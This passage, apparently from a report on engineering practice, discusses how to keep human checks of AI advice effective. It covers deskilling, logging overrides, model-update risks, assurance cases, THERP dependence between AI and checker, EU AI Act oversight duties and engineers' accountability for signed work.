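The evidence from work closer to engineering is more limited than the evidence from medicine. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students worked on the spacecraft task by hand or with one of three aids. Those with the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, had trouble going back to manual work. But the experiment was short, so it provides little evidence of what engineers forget over years.

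Lenharo describes a non-AI case in which accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Lenharo also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

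Surveys add little evidence about how much engineers rely on AI. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked 119 software practitioners about their habits. Many described AI as part of their routine and said they still verified its output, but the study did not test whether they could work without it.

### Which skills can an engineer afford to lose?

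Some skills should lapse. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues, trained on keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can treat many of those complications without open surgery.

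This is one surgeon's recollection, but it suggests that a skill can sensibly lapse only when there is another way to handle the failures it was for. The old skill became less necessary because surgeons found another method. Until then, a patient with a complication still needed someone who could operate the old way. Bainbridge gives a reason for caution in control rooms, where a more advanced system may make the operator's contribution more crucial.

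A company can let a skill lapse if nobody will have to use it when the AI is unavailable and nobody needs it to tell whether the AI is wrong. A stress engineer can probably forget how to convert one load-file format into another, provided that a separate program verifies the conversion. The same engineer still needs to know how to estimate the deflection of a cantilever, even if they only use it to check the AI, because that estimate exposed the 80 mm bar.

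There are at least three ways to keep the skills that matter:

- **Scheduled manual work.** Operators run a simulator session without the AI every month or two, or engineers do one analysis in twenty by hand. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose similar "AI-off" tests for trainee surgeons and point to aviation, where US regulators tell pilots to maintain their manual flying skills. Practice on a live grid is riskier than in a simulator, so it belongs in quiet hours with a colleague watching.
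- **Rotation.** An engineer spends part of the year on work that the AI doesn't do, such as inspections or testing. This also gives people a rest from supervising agents. It costs some efficiency, and it helps only if the other job uses the skill in question.
- **Unaided first estimates.** The engineer writes down a rough answer before opening the AI's. Vaishya and Vaish recommend this order for trainees, followed by a comparison in which they explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. The experiment by Spillner and colleagues showed that answering first can increase over-reliance, so the case for it here rests on practice. The estimates also give engineers a record of how accurate they are on their own.

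Vaishya and Vaish offer an opinion without data. A company that adopts any of these methods can find out whether it works by giving its engineers the same kind of unaided test every year.

### What to log once the tool is in use

Skill and trust both change after the trial ends, so the team needs a record of what engineers do with the advice. For each recommendation, the software should store the model version, the type of case, the advice, what the engineer looked at, how long they took, and whether they accepted, changed or overrode it. Engineers who override the advice should choose a short reason from a list that has room for a comment. Someone should add the outcome later.

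Outcomes are hard to track because design errors can take years to appear and nobody sees how a rejected plan would have performed. The team can partly make up for this by simulating rejected plans and independently rechecking a random sample of accepted ones. If the team rechecks 25 accepted plans a month and finds no errors in a year, the true share of wrong advice among accepted plans is probably below 1%.

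A team can detect over-reliance from the log before any outcomes are known. Suppose a switching tool makes 400 recommendations a month and is right 95% of the time in tests on similar cases. About 20 will be wrong. If operators change or reject only eight, they have accepted at least about 12 wrong ones. Rejecting 20 would not prove that they had caught the wrong ones, as Pieter's random rejections showed.

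How much people check seems to be an even earlier sign. In the companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, when the aid was still working properly, compared with 49% for students who followed the wrong diagnosis. A team could compute the same share from its own logs once it has listed which readings would verify each kind of advice.

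The measure can't show whether an engineer took in the readings they opened. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A log would have recorded a complete check, so a team also needs seeded errors in the simulator from time to time.

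### Warning signs

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers accept nearly everything | The month's cases were easy | Compare the number of rejections with the errors expected from tests |
| Reviews get shorter | People know the screens better | Time a proper check and count the reviews that are shorter |
| Overrides suddenly rise | Maintenance has created unusual cases | Sort the overrides by type of case and model version, then recheck some |
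| One shift differs greatly from the others | It gets different work | Compare the shifts on similar cases |
| Everyone gives the same reason for overrides | The tool has one known fault | Read the comments, and look for a default answer in the list |

Override counts vary partly by chance. If operators normally override 5% of 400 monthly recommendations, the count will usually fall between about 11 and 29. A month with 35 is worth investigating, although the count alone can't show whether the tool got worse or the operators trusted it less after hearing about an error at another company.

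Review times need to be compared with a fixed value, the time the check itself takes. If matching an agent's load cases with the specification takes four minutes, a fall in the typical review from twelve minutes to six may be the result of practice, but a fall to ninety seconds means that most reviewers have stopped checking the load cases against the specification.

### Why a better model can let more errors through

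Engineers learn where a tool tends to fail, but an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. Ruth uses the tool described earlier, whose errors clustered in 200 unusual cases out of 2,000. She has learned to check those cases and accept the rest, and her checks find every error. The supplier then improves the model, and the remaining errors may no longer fall in the cases she checks.

| | Old version | New version |
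|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,800 familiar cases | 18 | 50 |
| Errors in 200 unusual cases | 82 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Errors that get past Ruth | 18 | 50 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors, but nearly three times as many errors reach the plant because Ruth is checking the wrong cases. The supplier's announcement of higher accuracy would make her less likely to notice the problem.

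The team should keep a fixed set of test cases and run it on every new version before engineers use it. The most useful result is a list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If there are none, a short notice may do. If there are several of one kind, engineers need a briefing with examples and a simulator exercise seeded with the new version's errors. The team should also tell them what has improved, or they will keep checking for faults that the supplier has fixed.

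For the first few weeks after a model update, the team can recheck a larger sample of accepted advice. It should analyse the logs separately for each version, because an average over both would not accurately describe either one. The team can't take these steps if the supplier changes the model without telling them, so the contract should require advance notice and give the team the right to stay on the old version until the tests are complete.

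### When managers use the logs to discipline people

After an incident, managers may be tempted to use the log as evidence against whoever accepted a wrong switching plan. If they do, engineers will change what they record, and the log will stop revealing problems that still exist. If a manager reprimands an operator for overriding advice that later proved right, the others will learn that accepting advice is safer, and the log will soon show high agreement. If the manager instead punishes people for accepting wrong advice, they will reject sound advice, or leave a report open for ten minutes while they do something else so that they appear to have reviewed it.

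Before launch, the company should agree with its staff on who can see which records. One workable arrangement is to let engineers see their own full records, let a trainer outside the chain of command see individual records for coaching, and show managers only team totals. Pay and promotion should not depend on acceptance rates or review times. In very small teams, even totals can identify someone, so the company may have to combine data from several months or sites.

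Under this arrangement, a manager may not learn that an engineer accepts everything the AI recommends, so the trainer needs the authority to take that engineer off a task until they have retrained. The company also can't promise to keep the logs secret, since a regulator or court may demand them after a serious accident. It should tell engineers this at the start, because those who discover it during an investigation will have little reason to fill in the log honestly afterwards.

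## Building the safety case for engineer and AI together

Companies often answer worries about AI advice by saying that a human reviews the output. Whether this makes the work safer depends on what the reviewer does. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an assembly plant where an inspector had to watch each time an assembler tightened a certain part. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, but he asked the assembler instead. The assembler then watched the inspector rather than the meter on the wrench, and tightened the part until the inspector said it was fine.

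The procedure required two people, but the inspector was using a number from the person he was checking. An analyst who assumed that he would catch nine errors in ten would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. An engineer who checks an AI's load table against the AI's own summary is similarly relying on the source being checked. The claim that a human reviews the output therefore needs evidence, just as claims about the AI do.

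### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writer also has to explain why the larger claim follows from the smaller ones.

For example, a design loop for jet engine brackets might have an AI agent propose a shape, analyse the stress and revise the shape, while an engineer criticises each version. A second engineer checks the final analysis before release. The company allows at most 1 in 1,000 analyses to leave the loop with an error that could make a bracket too weak. The safety case's top claim is that the loop meets this limit for metal brackets under steady loads, with one named version of the AI model.

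| | Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | At most 1 in 100 of its analyses is wrong | Tests on cases with known answers, reported by type of part and load | The supplier has changed the model since the tests |
| Engineer | The checker misses at most 5% of the AI's errors | A trial with seeded errors under working conditions | Checkers expected errors in the trial but don't expect them at work |
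| Interface | The checker can see the original specification and the solver's input file, and can't release an outdated result | Attempts to release outdated results, all of which the software blocks | Engineers copy results into a spreadsheet without version numbers |
| Organisation | The checker has the time and authority to reject an analysis | Review times, and records of what happened after past rejections | Nobody has ever delayed a release |

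Multiplying the rates in the first two sub-claims gives 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 error in 2,000 analyses, half the permitted rate. The other two sub-claims are reasons why the trial results should hold on an ordinary working day. If the checker has only ten minutes for each analysis, a 5% miss rate from a trial without time pressure is weak evidence of how often the checker will miss errors.

To support these two claims with 95% confidence, the AI would have to complete about 300 test analyses without an error, and the checker would have to catch all of about 60 seeded errors. Both therefore have to perform better than claimed to pass tests of this size.

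An assurance case can also fail because its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The last column of the table is a partial defence against this. It works best if the person who fills it in gains nothing from the AI's approval.

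### Four unsafe interactions

The way the engineer and the AI work together can also cause failures, even if each did well in separate tests. Analysts use hazard analysis to look for such failures in advance. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they ask what would happen if someone gave a harmful instruction, left out a necessary one, or gave one at the wrong time. They can ask the same questions about advice in the bracket loop.

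| Unsafe interaction | How it could happen | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | The agent thins a wall but reports the stress from before the change, and the engineer approves the bracket | Software links each result to a version of the shape, and the checker estimates the stress separately | Software blocks outdated results in tests, and checkers catch seeded errors |
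| Right advice rejected | The agent warns of high stress at a bolt hole, and the engineer blames a coarse mesh | The engineer must refine the mesh before dismissing the warning | A colleague rechecks a sample of dismissed warnings |
| Advice too late | The agent finds an overload after the company has ordered the forging tools, so managers press for an exception | Nobody can order tools until the agent has run the critical load cases | Dates of analyses and orders in past projects |
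| Silence taken as approval | The report doesn't mention vibration because nobody asked for that analysis, and the engineer assumes there is no problem | The report marks every requirement as passed, failed or not checked | Test reports in which the organisers left out an analysis |

Rejecting good advice usually wastes time or reduces performance, but rejecting a correct warning can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong analysis. At Marshall, the staff explained away correct alarms for 17 hours. A company would miss this kind of accident if its hazard analysis counted only the cases where engineers accept wrong advice.

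A control for one hazard can make another worse. If the agent comments on every requirement so that its silence doesn't mislead anyone, an engineer may get 30 remarks on each bracket and start dismissing them without reading them. The list of requirements can also be incomplete if the agent compiled it, so an engineer should compile it from the specification before the agent starts.

Control rooms need the same analysis with different priorities. At the chemical plant with the clogged strainer, the operator could safely try pump B only until 14:06, so the hazard analysis there should set an expiry time for each kind of advice, after which the software withdraws it.

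### When the checker misses the same errors as the AI

Many companies won't have run a trial with seeded errors, and will estimate the checker's miss rate from other data, such as records of how well engineers check each other's work. If those records show that checkers miss 5% of errors, multiplying this by the AI's error rate of 1 in 100 gives an undetected error rate of 1 in 2,000. That estimate is valid only if the AI's errors are no harder to catch than those in the records, and if seeing the AI's answer doesn't affect the checker.

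Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and which engineers know as NUREG/CR-1278, gives formulas for cases where this is not so. Two tasks are dependent if failing one changes the chance of failing the other. Let *k* be the chance that the checker would miss an error if the tasks were independent. After a failure on the first task, the chance of failure on the second becomes:

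- low dependence: (1 + 19*k*)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6*k*)/7
- high dependence: (1 + *k*)/2
- complete dependence: 1

Each formula moves *k* towards certain failure by 5% of the remaining distance for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With *k* = 0.05, moderate dependence gives (1 + 0.3)/7 = 0.186, or about 19%. The table applies the formulas to an AI that is wrong once in 100 outputs.

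| Dependence | Errors the checker misses | Outputs that pass with an error | Errors released per 5,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Low | 10% | 1 in 1,030 | 5 |
| Moderate | 19% | 1 in 540 | 9 |
| High | 53% | 1 in 190 | 26 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 | 50 |

The bracket loop would meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 with no dependence and barely meet it with low dependence. With high dependence, it would release more than ten times as many errors as the simple multiplication predicts.

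When dependence is high, a better checker hardly helps. If the company cut the independent miss rate from 5% to 1%, the share of the AI's errors that the checker misses would fall only from 53% to 51%. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with the same checker, would cut that share from 53% to 10%. The company may therefore gain more by paying for a second software licence, or by giving the checker time to work from the original specification, than by paying for more training in how to read the agent's reports.

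The analyst must choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise picking the higher level when in doubt, and expect more dependence between tasks that are close together in time and place. They assume high dependence when one person reads out instructions and checks the partner who carries them out. By analogy, high dependence probably also applies to an engineer who reads the agent's summary and then looks through its files. Low or moderate dependence might apply to an engineer who recalculates the stress before opening the summary.

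The 5% is optimistic for routine work, because the handbook gives it as the estimate for a special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice. Swain and Guttmann estimate that people miss 10% of errors in ordinary checks with a written list and 20% in checks without one. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they based these figures on their own experience and on factory studies in which inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects. They also warn that checkers who think someone's work is reliable may miss a plainly visible error, which is a good description of automation bias.

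More checkers don't solve the problem either. In one experiment at an electronics factory, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, the next two found about 15% each, and later ones added little. For routine work, Swain and Guttmann assume that a second checker misses half of what the first one missed, and they don't count a third. A second checker would then reduce the best case from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, rather than to the 1 in 40,000 you would get if the second checker missed only 5% of what the first one missed.

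### What the formulas assume

The percentages in the formulas are judgements. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and wanted better data to replace them. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades without a documented technical basis.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence between errors, meaning how far a failure on one action raises the probability of failing a second towards certainty, from the mistakes of student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their results for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, while the handbook's three intermediate levels are 5%, 14% and 50%. But each result rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and a pair that no student failed together would have scored zero. The study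 gives reason to doubt the handbook's percentages, but its data are too sparse to replace them.

The handbook also covers only dependence that makes a second failure more likely. Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that one error can also make later success more likely. An engineer who has just caught the AI confusing two units will probably check the next analysis more carefully. Swain and Guttmann left such cases out because they thought them rare in nuclear plants, where people normally cooperate.

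Nobody fitted these formulas to AI errors. The handbook describes people who work in the same plant, with similar training and under the same stress. An AI doesn't get tired on a night shift, which removes one source of shared failure. But its wrong answers can be unusually well written, and the checker may see only what is in its files. Dependence could therefore be lower or higher than between two engineers.

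A single percentage can also hide the reason for the shared errors. Suppose a fifth of the AI's errors come from ambiguous sentences in specifications, and the checker always misreads these sentences the same way the AI does. The checker misses only 5% of the AI's other errors. It therefore misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of all the AI's errors, and if the AI errs in 1% of its outputs, about 1 in 420 outputs passes with an error. Hiding the AI's answer from the checker would not reduce the 24%, but phoning the customer about each ambiguous sentence might reduce it to 5% or less.

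In the NRC's newer dependency model, part of a method called IDHEAS, the analyst works out how a first failure changes the situation for later actions. If an AI gives a wrong answer, the analyst could ask whether it leaves the person checking it with less time, the wrong data or a false expectation. The analyst still needs numbers at the end, but also learns which problem to fix.

Measured results are better than any of these formulas, as Swain and Guttmann themselves say. If a company runs a trial with realistic AI errors under working conditions, the share of errors that checkers miss already includes the effect of dependence, so applying a formula would count that effect twice. Team B missed two of 20 seeded errors. With an AI that is wrong once in 100 outputs, it would let through about one error per 1,000 outputs. With only 20 seeded errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about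 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000. An assurance case should give that range as well as the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

### AI that writes or reviews safety analyses

Companies can also use AI to write the hazard analysis itself. In 2023 Simon Diemert and Jens Weber had ChatGPT suggest causes of hazards in a simple system, and concluded that language models may be useful to human analysts. In the same year, Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply the hazard analysis method STPA to automatic emergency braking and to the management of electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but might outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Language models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to how many hazards a current model would find.

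Even with better models, the main difficulty remains that nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with the AI's. An expert can quickly cross out a hazard that makes no sense, but has to think of a missing one to notice its absence. A long, tidy list from the AI makes it tempting to stop looking.

It therefore makes sense for engineers and AI to list hazards separately and then compare their lists. Suppose the engineers find 20 hazards and the AI finds 24, with 16 on both lists. Together they have found 28. The AI found 16 of the engineers' 20, or 80%, so if it finds 80% of all hazards, there are 24/0.8 = 30 in total and two are still missing. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If engineers and AI overlook the same unusual hazards, more than two are missing, and the comparison can't show how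 many. The comparison can give a reason to keep looking, but it isn't good evidence that a list is complete.

Regulators, too, could use AI to review the safety analyses that companies submit. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, examines how this might affect nuclear safety reviews, which can take months or years. Reviewers have time to think, several people look at the same application, and they have to give their reasons in writing, all of which should help against automation bias. But Stein argues that slow work creates its own problems. After a year of accurate AI summaries, reviewers may take the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem. They may lose the skill of checking a submission by hand, and each may assume that a colleague has already checked the AI's work.

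The evidence for this comes mostly from faster kinds of work. In one study that Stein cites, junior doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when researchers gave them wrong computer interpretations. In another, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so in a simulator. Teams of two or more were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Stein also discusses two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriot missile crews trusted the system when it misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and killed three people.

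None of these studies followed reviewers for months, so the claim that their attention would gradually decline is a prediction. Stein accepts that there is little direct evidence, because regulators have barely begun to use AI this way, but wants them to prepare before habits form. This is reasonable, since the most useful precaution would also provide the missing evidence. If a regulator occasionally inserted known errors into AI-assisted reviews and recorded what share its staff caught, it would find out within a year or two whether that share was falling.

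Stein also recommends regular reviews without AI and, for conclusions that matter to safety, having a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's. The AI's report should show how close each result is to the limit, and link each finding to the rule and source document behind it. Each judgement should have one named person responsible for it.

A further risk arises if a company writes its safety analysis with a language model and the regulator reviews it with the same one, because the model may well miss the same hazard both times. The two reviews could then be almost completely dependent, even though separate organisations carried them out. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking applicants which model they used and by having people search for hazards before running its own model.

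### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they should stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

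These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It came into force six days before that date, according to National Law Review. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, it is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how suppliers can comply. The AI literacy duty already applies, so companies that supply or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it.

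The Act classes only some engineering tools as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the category covers safety components, such as those used to manage the electricity supply. A tool that recommends switching actions on an overloaded grid could well qualify, while one that searches maintenance records probably doesn't. An agent that analyses brackets in a design office also seems to fall outside the category because the agent is not part of the finished product, even though its errors can end up in a jet engine. The Act therefore can't be a company's only reason to build an assurance case.

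Even where Article 14 applies, it mainly concerns what the system's design allows operators to do. A button that lets an operator reject advice satisfies part of the requirement, but doesn't show that operators reject wrong advice. A company that wants to show effective oversight still needs results from people using the system.

Aviation has a separate process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as part of a team. Companies can use the proposal to prepare, but it is a draft for comment, so it isn't binding and the final text may differ.

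### Technical standards and US nuclear guidance

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the system that shuts down the chemical reactor. In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that engineers use to develop one, which is useful for a design office. The report contains only guidance, but ISO and IEC planned a follow-up with requirements, TS 22440. A team should check the status of TS 22440 before citing either document in a contract.

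Under an older rule in aviation software, a human check can replace proof that a tool is reliable. The standard DO-178C requires a company to qualify a software tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its job, if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. The companion document DO-330 (2011) describes how to qualify a tool, with five levels of strictness that depend on what the tool's errors could do.

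Neither document covers the stress analysis of a bracket, but the trade-off is the same. If the engineer fully checks the AI's output, the company needs less evidence about the AI, and the safety of the product depends on that check. If the company wants to shorten the check, it needs more evidence about the AI and has to renew that evidence when the supplier changes the model. DUCTILE is a compromise. It has verified programs do the calculations, so the engineer can spend less time on the arithmetic and more on the inputs. The arrangement to avoid is one where a company skips the evidence about the AI because an engineer checks everything, and then shortens the check because the AI seems reliable.

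In the United States, NRC staff use NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012) to review how a nuclear plant's designers have dealt with human factors. As Stein describes it, designers have to justify what they automate, examine the monitoring work this creates, and show that operators can take over when the automation fails. These requirements also suit an AI adviser, although they predate language models. Stein points out that the NRC applies them to the plants it regulates but not to its own reviews, and would like it to apply them to both.

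The scientific basis for this guidance is still developing. Watkins and colleagues write that much of it comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and that the NRC set up its simulator programme to collect data on nuclear tasks. They found that people's general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged it. This suggests that a plant can't rely on one group of operators to show how others will respond to an adviser. Their report has no regulatory force, and a plant can't cite it as proof of compliance.

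### The duty of the engineer who signs

Law and professional codes also place duties on individuals. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers bars engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. It makes no exception for documents prepared by an AI. An engineer who sets the task, approves the plan and checks the inputs has a good argument that the work was under their control, and a much stronger one than an engineer who sees only the finished report.

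Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, similarly argue that an AI can't be a moral or legal agent, so accountability stays with people. When an AI agent carries out many steps, they think the engineer is responsible for the objectives, assumptions, intermediate decisions and methods of validation as well as the final output. They call on Brazil's engineering councils to write guidelines and codes of conduct for this. Their article states professional opinion, based on a round table at a 2025 congress, and does not itself create any duty.

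That standard is demanding because an agent may make hundreds of intermediate decisions in an hour, and an engineer who reviewed all of them might as well do the analysis by hand. A workable version would have the engineer review the decisions that could change the result, such as the choice of loads, supports and material, and let software record the rest.

### Can engineers answer for what they cannot check?

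Suppose a company expects an engineer to check and sign 40 analyses a week, and a proper check takes 90 minutes. That adds up to 60 hours, so the engineer has to skip some of the checking. If a bracket then fails, investigators will find the engineer's signature on the analysis. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and shields the company and the supplier, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. On this view, rules that require human oversight can make things worse, because they provide someone to blame without making the product safer.

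Defenders of individual responsibility are right that someone has to answer for a design and that an AI can't, but this doesn't settle who that person should be. A manager who set the target of 40 analyses had more control over the quality of the checks than the engineer did.

Another reply is that responsibility makes people more careful. Stein cites experiments from 2000 in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission when they worked with automation. Following procedures alone did not give the same protection. Still, an accountable engineer with ten minutes can't do a 90-minute check, and may respond by rejecting sound work or leaving the job.

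Engineers have also long signed for things they can't inspect. Few have read the source code of their finite-element program or tested the steel they specify. They rely on the supplier's validation and their own rough estimates. The same approach can work for AI, although past use is weaker evidence for an AI agent than for a conventional solver. A solver normally gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can learn something about the next result from decades of use. An agent may set up the same problem differently tomorrow, and a new version may fail on cases that the old one handled well.

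Finally, an engineer can refuse to sign. Professional codes support this, and it is probably the strongest protection an individual has. But Stein warns that formal rules on independent review won't be enough if challenging the AI puts people behind schedule or their managers punish them for it. The right to refuse also does little to protect engineers if using it would lose them their next promotion.

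The objection is convincing when the engineer lacks the time, information or authority for a real check, but much weaker otherwise. A company can address it by dividing responsibility according to what each person controls. Managers are responsible for the number of analyses and the time allowed. A checker who spends 90 minutes on each analysis and does nothing else can sign 26 in a 40-hour week, so a weekly target of 40 needs a second checker or a shorter list of brackets that require a full check. Whoever approved the AI is responsible for its test results. The engineer is responsible for the check, and the signature should state what it covered: "Loads, supports and peak stress checked against the specification. Fatigue data not checked; approved by the materials group."
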